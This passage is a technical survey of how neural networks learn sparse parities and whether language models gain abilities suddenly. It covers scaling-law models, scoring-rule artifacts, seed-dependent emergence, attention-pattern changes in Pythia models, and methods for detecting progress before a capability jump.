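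**Parameters.** The model contains only the $N$ most common skills, so the loss on all the others remains.

Training after the model has learned the $N$-th skill wastes steps, and stopping earlier leaves some parameters unused. The best choice is therefore $T \propto N^{\alpha+1}$, which makes the total compute proportional to $N^{\alpha+2}$.

These laws apply to very long lists of skills. In a simulation with 50,000 skills and $\alpha = 0.1$, the loss fell noticeably faster than the power law, because when $\alpha$ is this small, skills beyond the 50,000th would still contribute a large part of the loss.

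Nam and colleagues show that the same laws hold, with all the same exponents, in a model without sudden steps. In this model, a single parameter $w_j$ replaces the product $a_jb_j$, and the strength becomes $1 - e^{-p_jt}$, which rises fastest at the start. A power law in the total loss is therefore not evidence that the underlying skills appear suddenly. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the same exponents for model size and data from percolation, a theory of how random clusters form. It suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

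### The test on real networks

To test the model, Nam and colleagues trained two-layer networks of width 1,000 with SGD on five tasks, with $k = 3$, $n = 32$ and $\alpha = 0.6$. A real network first has to find the functions $g_j$, so it learns more slowly than the model. They represented this delay with a single constant that slows every skill equally, and fitted it to a network trained on only one skill, which learned at 1/22 of the model's speed. The model then predicted when each skill would appear in the networks trained on all five. These networks took longer than predicted to finish learning each skill, because several neurons contribute to a skill and grow at different speeds.

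Predictions for data and width used one constant each, again fitted on a single skill. To learn a skill, the network needed about four hidden neurons and about 800 examples of that skill, close to the benchmark of $n^{k-1} = 1{,}024$ for one parity of this size. These predictions were rougher. With far fewer than 800 examples of a skill, the network learned less of it than predicted. With only ten hidden neurons, the outcome depended partly on chance. In one of ten runs the network learned the fourth skill but not the third, and in another it learned almost none of the second.

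A transformer trained on five tasks with $\alpha = 0.9$ also learned task $j$ at a time proportional to $j^{\alpha+1}$. These experiments test when individual skills are learned, but five skills are too few to test the exponents of the total loss.

### Skills that the model already contains

One objection to the model is that it starts with finished parity functions, although finding the relevant bits is the hard part. The constant 1/22 measures that difficulty but does not explain it. One constant is enough only because all five parities are equally hard. At $n = 100$, one more relevant bit could delay learning a task about as much as making the task 100 times rarer. If some parities were harder than others, frequency alone would not determine the order of learning.

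*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* answers the objection for a related problem with Gaussian inputs. The target is a sum of functions that each depend on one hidden direction, and direction $j$ has strength $j^{-\beta}$ up to a constant. The network starts with none of these directions. Its neurons can move toward several directions at once, and they affect one another through the squared loss. The paper proves that online SGD still learns each of the strongest directions in a sharp transition at a predictable time. Once a neuron has fitted a direction, that direction contributes almost nothing to the gradient, so the other neurons move toward the remaining directions with little interference.

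The loss again follows a power law. For $\beta = 0.8$, learning direction $j$ lowers the loss by an amount proportional to $j^{-1.6}$, as in the parity model with $\alpha = 0.6$, and the exponent for width is also the same, $-0.6$. At a fixed learning rate, however, the exponent for time is $-0.75$, twice as steep as in the parity model. This is because halving a task's frequency halves both its gradient and its share of the loss, whereas halving a direction's strength halves its gradient but quarters its share of the loss. If the learning rate is instead matched to the total number of examples, the exponent for examples is $-0.375$, as in the parity model.

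The proof makes its own simplifying assumptions. The hidden directions are orthogonal, and their number can grow only as a small power of $n$. The initial weights are tiny, and each neuron's output weight is tied to the length of its incoming weight vector.

### Skills that compete or build on one another

Nam and colleagues' model also treats the skills as independent, but in practice the optimizer can make them compete. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network with Adam on two parities, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer parity took only about twice as long to learn, and its rapid progress began just after the network had finished learning the common one, a pattern they call the domino effect.

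The explanation is clearest for sign SGD, which Adam resembles. The common task determines nearly all the signs while its gradient is larger. Once the network has learned the common task, that gradient vanishes, and the rare task determines the signs of steps that are still full size. In a simplified model of two tasks, the rare task's learning time grew like $1/p$ under plain SGD and leveled off at twice the common task's under sign SGD, with Adam in between. Michaud and colleagues also used Adam, which may be why their learning times grew more slowly than $1/p_j$.

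The paper describes this competition with a second equation. If $u_j$ is the part of skill $j$ that the network has not yet learned, then

$$\frac{du_j}{dt} = -\eta\, \frac{p_j u_j}{\sum_i p_i u_i + c} ,$$

where $c$ represents effort lost to noise. With power-law frequencies, the solution implies that learning $J$ skills takes a time with two parts, one proportional to $J$ and one proportional to $c\,J^{\alpha+1}$. When little effort is lost, the total loss therefore falls like $T^{-\alpha}$. Once the second part dominates, the loss falls like $T^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$, as it does for independent skills. Competition of this kind changes the exponent but still produces a smooth total.

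Skills can also depend on one another. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) lists the independence of tasks as one of the main limitations of multitask sparse parity and introduces a version in which some tasks build on others. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) measured how such dependence affects the loss. The experiments began with 64 independent parities of order 2, for which the drop in the total loss was 22.6 times as wide as the drop for the median task.

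They then trained a network on 32 composite tasks, each combining its own parity with one shared by several tasks. The combining rule was NAND, which returns 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise, so knowing just one of the two parities lowers the loss. A learner that knows neither can give the answer 1 a probability of 3/4, for an average loss of 0.81 bits. A learner that knows one is certain of the answer when that parity is 0 and has to guess when it is 1, for an average loss of half a bit. In the example they highlight, the loss paused near half a bit once the network had learned the task's own parity, and fell again when it learned the shared one.

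In this theory, a network next learns the skill with the highest ratio of frequency to difficulty, where the difficulty depends on what the network already knows. Changing how often tasks appear in the data can therefore change the order in which they are learned. When composite tasks were only 1.1 times as common as the simpler tasks they built on, the network learned the simpler ones first. When they were five times as common, it learned most of the composite tasks first, apparently without building on the simpler ones.

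Minniti and colleagues also suggest that a power law in skill frequencies could come from a hierarchy of skills. If each level contains ten times as many skills as the level below it, and each skill is 25 times as rare, the frequencies fall roughly like $j^{-1.4}$, which corresponds to $\alpha = 0.4$. The individual frequencies do not have to follow a power law exactly, as long as the number of skills and their rarity each grow by a constant factor from one level to the next.

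### Tasks without control bits

The control bits tell the network which parity to compute, but real data rarely includes such a label. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, trained a one-layer transformer without control bits. It read 16 random bits and then had to predict 16 more, each the parity of three of the first 16. The total loss dropped sharply each time the network learned one of the 16 parities, with long plateaus in between. The order and timing of the drops varied with the random initial weights. At one drop, two of the network's attention heads shifted from reading all the bits almost equally to reading the three relevant ones. When Baherwani and colleagues biased the attention toward the correct bits from the start, the network learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once.

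The steps were visible in the total loss because there were only 16 parities, each contributing an equal share. A smooth total loss requires many more skills, or drops that overlap in time.

This experiment only partly addresses the objection. The position of each output bit still identifies the parity, so the network does not have to infer which skill applies from the content of the input. Also, no single prediction requires several of these parities.

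## Sudden gains in language models

Baherwani and colleagues designed their task of 16 parities as a controlled version of something they had seen in real language models, which also gain some abilities suddenly. Explaining those gains by analogy with sparse parity takes four premises:

- Language models gain some abilities abruptly.
- The jump is in the model's predictions and is not an effect of the scoring rule.
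- The cause is slow learning of a sparse combination. The model has to pick out a few relevant inputs among many, and gets little or no credit for finding only some of them.
- More scale shortens the wait or improves the odds of success.

### Jumps over time and jumps across sizes

A parity plateau is a period in the training of a single network. The debate about language models began with a different comparison, between finished models of different sizes. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They collected dozens of examples from published results, including these:

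| Ability | Model family | Parameters at which scores rose above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| The same arithmetic | LaMDA | 68 billion |
| Truthful answers to misleading questions (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion |

The size at which an ability appears varies between models. LaMDA needed five times as many parameters as GPT-3 to do the same arithmetic, and Wei and colleagues add that better training data can lower the size required. Failure at one size also didn't reliably predict failure at a larger one. When GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, its developers suspected its architecture or training objective, but PaLM later succeeded with the same basic design.

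When a skill appears suddenly during training, it can also appear suddenly as model size increases. Suppose a small model learns a skill after 400,000 steps, and each doubling of model size halves the number of steps needed. If every model trains for 143,000 steps, the two smallest sizes finish without the skill, but the third learns it after 100,000 steps. The number of steps needed falls smoothly with size, but the finished models show a jump between the second and third sizes. Longer training would move that jump to a smaller size.

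The reverse inference is weaker, because a jump across sizes may appear only because researchers tested few sizes. In early 2023, OpenAI's public interface offered GPT-3 in four sizes, and the largest was 26 times as big as the next. Performance could improve steadily between those two sizes and still look like a sudden jump.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that pretraining loss links the effects of training time and model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested copies saved throughout training on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. Du and colleagues proposed calling an ability emergent if models lack it at a higher loss and have it at a lower one. On this definition,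 a larger model gains an ability sooner because it reaches the necessary loss sooner. Losses are comparable only between models that were trained on similar text and split it into tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same way.

From the start, researchers had noticed sudden gains within a single training run. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) reports that OpenAI's first GPT model, at some point during its month of training, became much better at telling positive sentences from negative ones, a task nobody had trained it for.

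### How much the scoring rule explains

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability $q$, and $q$ rises smoothly with the model's size. If the answer has $d$ tokens and the errors are independent, then

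$$\text{exact-match accuracy} = q^d, \qquad \text{expected number of wrong tokens} = d\,(1-q).$$

Suppose an answer has five tokens and $q$ rises from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The expected number of wrong tokens falls by one at each step, from 3.5 to 0.5, while exact-match accuracy rises from 0.2% to 3%, 17% and 59%. On a test of 100 questions, the model with $q = 0.3$ would usually score zero and seem to lack the ability altogether.

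Schaeffer and colleagues tested this account on GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size, but the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the small models scored slightly above chance. Schaeffer and colleagues also examined claims of emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. More than 92% of the claims relied on one of two scoring rules, exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option and none otherwise. They also created a jump in the scores of image-processing networks by counting only the images that a network reproduced with an error below some cutoff.

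Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers already improved among models too small to score above chance. They thought scoring without partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, because abilities also emerge on many classification tasks. They added that the jump in final-answer accuracy on multi-step problems does not explain why the quality of the intermediate steps also rises suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that some claimed emergent abilities are artifacts, without denying that language models can have emergent abilities.

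The objection does not cover every case. On a single sparse parity, the loss stays flat and then drops, even though it is a continuous measure. Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss on a given task falls smoothly, and they cite scaling laws in support. But scaling laws describe the average loss over a large amount of text, and in the experiments with many parities, sudden steps averaged out to a smooth curve. Determining whether a language model gains an ability suddenly therefore requires a continuous measure of that ability alone.

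The continuous measure also has to suit the task. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of adding 10 and 11. The answers 22 and 11 each have one wrong digit, so counting wrong digits scores them equally, although 22 is off by one and 11 is off by ten. A score that ignores the structure of the task can rise smoothly without measuring progress on it.

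Du and colleagues ran into a related problem with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the probabilities a model gives to the options, so lower is better. Schaeffer and colleagues had shown that jumps in LaMDA's multiple-choice results disappeared under this score. With four options, a model that gives each a probability of one quarter scores 0.75, while a model that gives all the probability to a random option averages 1.5. A model can therefore halve its score by becoming less confident, without learning anything about the answers.

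This happened on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and on its Chinese counterpart, C-Eval. While the pretraining loss was above about 2.2, the Brier score improved but stayed no better than 0.75, the chance level, and accuracy and the probability of the correct option also stayed at chance. Once the loss fell below that, all three measures improved, so the threshold did not come from the scoring rule.

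But performance climbed gradually after the threshold, whereas error drops steeply at the end of a parity plateau. Du and colleagues saw the same gradual climb on grade-school mathematics problems in both languages, but they scored those only by exact match. An average over thousands of questions may hide many separate jumps, or there may be no such jumps. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that continuous measures smooth out some jumps and leave others in place. Textbooks still present the question as open. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, introduces emergent abilities as sudden and then notes that researchers dispute the suddenness.

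### When scale changes the odds

Scaling studies usually train one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of each size, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights and the order of the data. In the main experiment, small transformers learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, writing the answer backwards and with markers to help align the digits. They were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the 200 runs split into two clusters, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed.

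The mean accuracy at a given size is then

$$\bar A = \pi\, a_{\text{success}} + (1-\pi)\, a_{\text{failure}} ,$$

where $\pi$ is the share of runs that succeed. As the models grew, both $\pi$ and the accuracy of the successful runs rose gradually. The most common result, which is what a researcher with a single run is likely to see, jumped.

For example, suppose models of four increasing sizes have a 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% chance of success. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 71% chance of seeing a clean switch from failure to success, at a size that depends on luck. Ordinary parity training is similar in that wider networks succeed more often, probably in part because they contain more neurons with lucky initial weights.

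There was also a real threshold, at a smaller model size than the jump. No one-layer model could add longer numbers, however wide it was. Successful runs first appeared at three layers when Zhao and colleagues varied the depth, and at two attention heads per layer when they varied the width. At those sizes the results immediately split into two clusters, though most runs still failed. With a single run per size, the smallest workable model can therefore look much larger than it is. Parity networks can also fail to find a solution that they are able to represent.

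Zhao and colleagues still found the two clusters when they replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer. The clusters therefore did not come from all-or-nothing scoring.

The researchers could not afford to train large language models from scratch 80 times, so they took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, randomized the last attention layer and the output layer, and trained them further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mix, most runs of the smaller model scored close to zero. At 10%, the runs split into a cluster near zero and another at or above 25%, the score expected from random guessing. When the share of MMLU questions was above 20%, all 80 runs scored around chance or better. The larger model did so in every run with a share of only 10%. The loss on MMLU answers also formed clusters,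 but the ordinary training loss did not.

A score near zero means that the model did not produce a valid answer letter, so these clusters mainly separate models that learned the answer format from models that did not. Following the format is a discrete skill, but it is very different from the knowledge that MMLU is supposed to measure.

Some splits between runs also differ from the one in parity training. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. The training sentences fitted both the correct rule, based on grammatical structure, and a simpler one based on word order. With three layers, most runs applied neither rule consistently and scored about 70% on sentences where the two rules give different results. With six layers, most runs scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The runs that scored 0% had thoroughly learned the wrong rule,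 whereas a network that fails on a parity has learned nothing that helps it predict the label.

### Attention patterns in the Pythia models

Baherwani and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that sparse selection delays abilities in real language models. They studied Pythia, a family of models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. They used models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten training runs of each size from different initial weights. Each run lasted 143,000 steps, and after the first 512 steps the saved copies are about 1,000 steps apart.

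Each test was a single piece of text with one correct next token. The model had to finish a repeated string, complete a word that had appeared earlier, continue a numbered list, or work out which of two people a sentence referred to. Baherwani and colleagues counted an ability as present when the model ranked the correct token as most likely, and searched for the first saved copy of the model that did so.

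For the repeated string, all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, while some of the smaller models never did. Runs of the same size learned it at very different times, and larger models learned it earlier on average. On all four tests, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two consecutive saved copies, less than 1% of the training run apart. Since this probability is continuous, the scoring rule cannot have produced the jump.

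The jumps coincided with changes in attention. Before the jump on the repeated string, two important attention heads spread their weights almost evenly over the earlier tokens. Afterwards, one attended to the previous token and the other to the token to copy.

To test whether such changes cause the jump, Baherwani and colleagues ran the model saved just after the jump on the test text and recorded each head's attention weights. They then ran the model saved just before the jump on the same text, forcing one head at a time to use the recorded weights and leaving everything else unchanged. They set aside heads whose attention had merely shifted toward the first token, a common and uninformative pattern, and from the rest picked the 16 that most raised the probability of the correct token. Forcing all 16 at once recovered most of the gain, and forcing fewer recovered less.

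So the earlier copy could already use the right information once its attention was directed there. But tasks like copying depend mostly on attending to the right place, so the transplant supplies much of the answer. Baherwani and colleagues also chose the heads by their effect on the same text they used to measure the combined gain, which makes that gain look larger. The transplant also cannot show why the patterns took so long to form.

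Within the copying task, the jump came at different times for different strings, even in the same model, so a benchmark that averaged over strings would have shown a smoother rise. In seven of the ten largest models, Baherwani and colleagues compared the sets of 16 heads for pairs of strings. On average, 23% of the heads that appeared in either set appeared in both, compared with 5% for randomly chosen heads. The strings thus relied on some of the same heads, even though the model learned to copy them at different times. The gradual climb that Du and colleagues saw on MMLU could be an average over many such jumps, though nobody has shown that it is.

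### What makes a pattern slow to find

The synthetic task can be used to study why the patterns form late, because its correct pattern is known. With three relevant bits among 16, each output bit could depend on any of 560 sets of bits. Baherwani and colleagues then varied the parity order and the input length. With eight input bits, the transformer learned every parity order. With 16, orders near eight were hardest, and with 32, it learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps except parities of one bit or of all 32.

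The number of candidate sets follows the same pattern. Among 16 bits there are 12,870 sets of eight but only one set of 16. The full parity was probably also easy because a transformer starts with its attention spread almost evenly, which is already the right pattern when every bit matters. Ordinary ReLU networks with Gaussian initial weights lack this advantage, and they fail on long full parities.

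Biasing the attention toward the relevant bits also worked on these harder parities. A model that had made almost no progress on parities of order eight in 10,000 steps learned them in under 1,000 with the bias. Computing the parity was easy once the model attended to the right bits.

They found similar delays in a task without parities. A row of cells changes step by step, and a random lookup table determines each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbors. The model has to infer from the earlier rows which of 256 tables applies. Longer rows made the plateau longer, although the rule stayed just as simple, and with 512 cells the model made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When its attention was biased toward the three relevant cells, the plateau lasted about 100 steps at every length. In most random tables, a single cell gives some information about the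 outcome, so a long plateau does not require a task like parity, where knowing only some of the relevant bits gives no information about the answer. Having few relevant positions in a long text may be enough.

These experiments also show that scale doesn't always help. More attention heads helped on both tasks, even when the total width was fixed and each head was therefore smaller. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a pattern independently, much as the many neurons in a wide network do when it learns a parity. But more layers hurt on the parity task: a one-layer transformer solved it reliably, while models with eight or twelve layers had not solved it after 10,000 steps. The larger Pythia models differ from the smaller ones in several ways at once, so we can't tell from their earlier success which kind of growth was responsible. Zhao and colleagues also found a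 counting task on which, over a range of sizes, wider models did worse on average because fewer runs succeeded.

The wait before a sudden gain also depends on the architecture. The MLP-Mixer, a network that replaces attention with a fixed learned mixture of positions, learned the parity task about ten times as fast as the transformer but did worse on the cells.

### Percolation and composition

Sudden gains can also come from causes other than slow search. Lubana and colleagues trained a small transformer on an artificial language with a grammar and rules about which words make sense together. The rules let a man walk, for example, but not a telephone. The language had 900 things or people, 18,000 properties and ten classes such as "human". The model wrote sentences freely, unscrambled shuffled ones, and wrote sentences from given words.

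The model learned the grammar within about 100 steps. After about 1,000 steps, it suddenly began to follow the rules for which subjects, verbs and objects go together. Soon afterwards, its scores on unscrambling and on writing from given words jumped. After about 10,000 steps, it began to learn which descriptions fit which things, including pairs it had never seen together.

Lubana and colleagues explain this last gain with percolation, the theory of how separate clusters in a random network join up. Draw a link between a thing and a property whenever the training text has paired them. If the text links "man" to "walk" and "stoic", and "lawyer" to "walk", then a chain of links connects "lawyer" to "stoic", and the model can infer that the pair makes sense. When links are few, most chains are short. Once the share of possible links passes about

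$$p_c \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{|E|\,|K|}} ,$$

where $|E|$ is the number of things and $|K|$ the number of properties, one large cluster forms and grows quickly. A class with 90 things and 1,800 properties has 162,000 possible pairs, and about 400 links are enough to reach this point.

If the number of links grows in proportion to training time, the gain should come at a time proportional to $\sqrt{|K|}$, where $|K|$ is the number of properties. It did, and quadrupling the number of properties doubled the wait. This account did not explain the jump in unscrambling descriptive sentences, where the wait grew like $|K|^{1.5}$, or eightfold for four times as many properties. With twice as many things, that exponent rose to nearly 2.

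A learner with unlimited computing power could identify a sparse parity from a few dozen examples, but under percolation it could not connect a class until the text contained enough links. Repeated passes over a fixed dataset can solve a parity, whereas repeating the same text adds no links. Varying the amount of repetition in a language model's training would therefore help to distinguish percolation from parity learning.

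A third explanation is composition, where an ability needs several skills at once. The ability fails until all of them are good enough, so its score behaves like the product $q^d$ and can rise suddenly even if each skill improves smoothly. Parity learning also involves a product, but its factors speed up one another's growth, so the predictions themselves change suddenly.

Definitions of emergence also differ between the accounts. Lubana and colleagues call an ability emergent only if several tasks improve together because the model has learned a structure the tasks share. By that standard, a network that suddenly learns a single parity has not gained an emergent ability, because no other task improves with it.

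### Differences between text and parity

Most tasks in language offer partial signals. On eight of the 12 benchmarks that Du and colleagues used, including reading comprehension and common-sense questions, scores improved from the beginning of training. On the six BIG-Bench tasks of Wei and colleagues, the loss improved before the accuracy did. A parity of six bits becomes far easier to learn when the label also contains a term of order 3, and ordinary text may contain many such partial signals. Where it does, the long waits seen with sparse parity are a poor guide to how a language model will learn.

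Language skills also share parts, whereas finding one randomly chosen parity gives no information about the next. Baherwani and colleagues trained models with 160 million parameters on artificial data before training them on text. They used either strings of matched brackets or sequences from neural cellular automata, which are grids of cells that a small neural network updates step by step. Across four random seeds, models trained first on either kind of data were quicker to learn to complete a word that had appeared earlier, even counting the extra training. They were not consistently quicker to learn to continue numbered lists. Four seeds are few when the timing varies so much, but the result suggests that a pattern learned on one kind of data can speed up learning on another.

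Training after the main phase also changes a model's abilities. In the survey by Wei and colleagues, fine-tuning on written instructions made models with eight billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and improved only those with around 100 billion. Other researchers soon got the benefit in smaller models of a different design. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) cites 2024 work by Charlie Snell and colleagues in which fine-tuning let smaller models use abilities they already had but could not use before. Zhao and colleagues read the same work as evidence that small models may have enough capacity for a task but see too few examples of it in ordinary text. On that reading, a sudden gain between model sizes partly reflects how rare the task is, as it did for the rarest parities in the networks that learned many parities.

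Reinforcement learning can make a task more like parity than learning from the original text was. If a model is rewarded only for a completely correct answer, a nearly correct attempt earns no more than a hopeless one. Comparing pretrained models does not show how often this happens.

The models in these studies are also small. The largest Pythia model that Baherwani and colleagues examined has less than a thousandth of the parameters that PaLM needed for Word in Context. They tested four elementary abilities and left open whether attention patterns also limit more complex abilities in larger models. Their parity task differs even from copying text, because the relevant bits are always in the same positions, whereas a head that copies has to find whichever earlier word matches the current one.

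## Detecting progress before the jump

If a network's weights approach a solution long before its loss falls, an observer who tracks the weights might get early warning of a new ability. The warning may show only that something in the network is changing, but it is more useful if it also identifies the ability or predicts when it will appear. A network trained on a single parity has only one ability to gain, so any sign of change identifies it. A language model learns many things at once, so a sign of change could come from any of them.

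### What the observer must already know

Barak and colleagues tracked how far the weights move as a network learns parity. This measure can be computed without knowing $S$, but it is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as a run on random labels. Predicting when the jump will happen also requires earlier runs that show how far the weights usually move before it.

With more knowledge, an observer can forecast the jump from a single run. In the simplified PolyNet with $k = 4$ and a relevant weight $w$ that starts at 1, $1/w^2$ falls linearly with time and reaches zero when the weight becomes infinite, just after the error drops. At $w = 1.2$ it equals 0.69, so 31% of the time until it reaches zero has passed, although the network's predictions are still effectively no better than chance. But misjudging the weight by 5% at that point makes the predicted length of the run up to 17% too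 short or 33% too long, and assuming a parity order of 3 makes it almost twice the real length. The calculation also requires knowing $S$ and assumes gradients without noise.

Other measures require the algorithm that the network will learn. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer that learned to add two numbers and take the remainder after division by 113. They took the trained network apart and found that it represents the numbers $a$ and $b$ by sines and cosines at a few frequencies $f$. It then scores each possible answer $c$ by adding up terms of the form

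$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi f\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right),$$

which all reach their maximum together only at the right answer.

Nanda and colleagues used this to build two measures. The first is the loss when only the important frequencies are kept in the output, which began to fall before the ordinary loss on new examples did. The second is the loss on training examples when only those frequencies are removed, which rose before the jump because the network relied less and less on memorized answers. Both measures show what the network is learning as well as that it is learning. But the important frequencies vary between runs, and Nanda and colleagues identified them from the finished network, so the measures can explain a jump only after it has happened.

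### Attention during the plateau

An observer who knows which inputs matter, but not how the network will combine them, can track where the network attends. Gopalani and Hu (2025) did this in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* for small transformers, mainly on a task called the moving-window sum. The network reads 16 random numbers from 1 to 16. It must copy the first one and then write the sum of each neighboring pair, modulo 17.

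The sums resemble a parity of order 2, because knowing only one number of a pair gives almost no information about the answer. It rules out just one of the 17 possible results, which is about 0.09 of the 4.09 bits needed.

If $A_{ij}$ is the attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $\Omega$ is the set of pairs that the solution uses, the progress measure is the share of attention in the right places:

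$$\frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega} |A_{ij}|}{\sum_{(i,j)} |A_{ij}|} .$$

Gopalani and Hu trained a network with one layer and one attention head on fresh batches of 256 examples. The share of correct attention rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8. Between steps 50 and 150, the share increased noticeably while the loss barely moved, and the loss dropped sharply afterward.

They found sudden learning on six other tasks too, although the plateau was very short for reversing and copying. On most of the tasks, the networks solved an easy part of the problem during the plateau:

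| Task | What the network does during the plateau |
|---|---|
| Moving-window sum | Copies the first number correctly |
| Running total of a sequence | Gets the first total right, which is also a copy |
| Reordering a sequence as instructed | Writes the right items in the wrong order |
| Adding numbers of up to four digits | Gets the leading digit right, which is 0 or 1 |
| Counting how often each item occurs | Repeats one output almost everywhere |
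| Reversing a sequence | Repeats outputs |
| Copying a sequence | Repeats outputs |

Two other signs of the plateau can be measured without knowing the solution. On the moving-window sum, the networks began to repeat themselves, and within about 50 steps roughly 80% of outputs equaled the next one. The network's internal vectors for different output positions also became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means the same direction), except at the first position, which the network already predicted correctly. Both signs faded as the share of correct attention rose.

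Early in training, the network used only a few distinct outputs even in the running-total task, where neighboring answers are never equal, so the repetition did not come from the data. Repetition seems easy to learn. When Gopalani and Hu asked the network to output the first number 16 times in a row, the loss had no noticeable plateau.

Gopalani and Hu then changed the attention directly. Multiplying the attention at the correct positions by 10 from the start made the network learn faster and limited the peak similarity of its internal vectors to about 0.6. Multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 prolonged both the plateau and the repetition. They also gave a new network the attention weights and embeddings (the vectors that represent the input symbols) of a trained one and trained only the later layers, which removed the plateau. The plateau remained when they instead supplied the trained fully connected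 layers, or the embeddings without the attention weights. Learning the attention was therefore the slow part, and the progress measure tracks something that affects when the jump happens. Gopalani and Hu leave open why attention takes so long to learn.

The repetition and the parallel vectors also appear in language models. Gopalani and Hu had Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters generate eight tokens in response to each of 100 science questions. The average similarity between the vectors started between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose above 0.9 within a few training steps. In the seven-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, it fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600.

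Anyone with access to a model can measure these signs, but they mark a general stage at the start of training. The Pythia models of Baherwani and colleagues learned to continue a repeated string at widely scattered points in runs of 143,000 steps, so a signal that fades in the first few hundred steps could not show when those jumps would happen. The attention patterns that made the ability appear in an earlier copy of the model came from a copy saved after the jump, so an observer could not have obtained them beforehand.

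Entropy is a possible substitute, since it measures how widely a head spreads its attention and can be computed without knowing the right pattern. In the task with 16 parities, Baherwani and colleagues point to two heads whose entropy dropped at the same time as the loss. This helps locate the change inside the network but gives little advance warning.

### Fine-tuning an earlier copy

Another approach treats the network as a black box and measures how much extra training it needs to show an ability. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* to forecast the abilities of larger models. Fine-tuning on a task allowed weaker models to score above chance, and more fine-tuning data extended this to even weaker models.

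They described the score of a model with pretraining loss $L$, after fine-tuning on $m$ examples, as

$$\text{score} = A\,\max\big(E(m) - L,\; 0\big) + B, \qquad E(m) = c_0 + c_1 (\log m)^{c_2} .$$

Here $B$ is the score before the ability appears, $A$ is how fast the score rises afterward, and $E(m)$ is the threshold. The method is to fine-tune weak models on datasets of different sizes, fit the constants, and extrapolate to the handful of worked examples in an ordinary prompt. This gives the loss at which a model should gain the ability without fine-tuning.

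Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to saved copies of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it on models with 7 and 13 billion. The predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss on all four benchmarks. They then removed the strongest copies from the fit to test how early a forecast could succeed. For MMLU and grade-school mathematics problems, the first models above the threshold had used 4.3 and 3.9 times as much computation as the strongest model in the fit. For judging whether sentences are grammatical and for common-sense questions, the factors were only 2.3 and 1.9. The mathematics forecasts were also erratic, with one failure between two successes.

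They could not check one of their forecasts. Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters solved almost none of the programming problems in APPS, a hard benchmark. The formula put the threshold at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion.

The model of many parities by Nam and colleagues suggests why such a method could work. In that model, the strength $R$ of a skill with frequency $p$ follows an S-shaped curve, and $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$ grows at the rate $2p$. Fine-tuning on that skill alone raises the rate to 2. If the skill starts at a millionth of its final strength, then halfway to the jump it is still at only a thousandth, too little to show in the loss. But fine-tuning from that point takes half as long as it would have at the start. The fine-tuning time needed falls linearly during ordinary training and reaches zero when the skill would have appeared without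 fine-tuning.

Language models may work differently. Snell and colleagues do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability it already has. Their method also requires someone to name the ability in advance and supply training examples of it, so it cannot predict an ability that nobody has thought to test. They also measured average scores on whole benchmarks. When a single skill appears can depend heavily on the random seed, as it did in the Pythia models, and no forecast based only on the loss can account for that.

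### Splitting up the loss

To find changes without naming an ability first, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split the loss in two ways. They followed each example separately, and they divided each change in its loss among different directions of movement in the weights. Between two saved copies of the model, the change for an example $x$ is approximately

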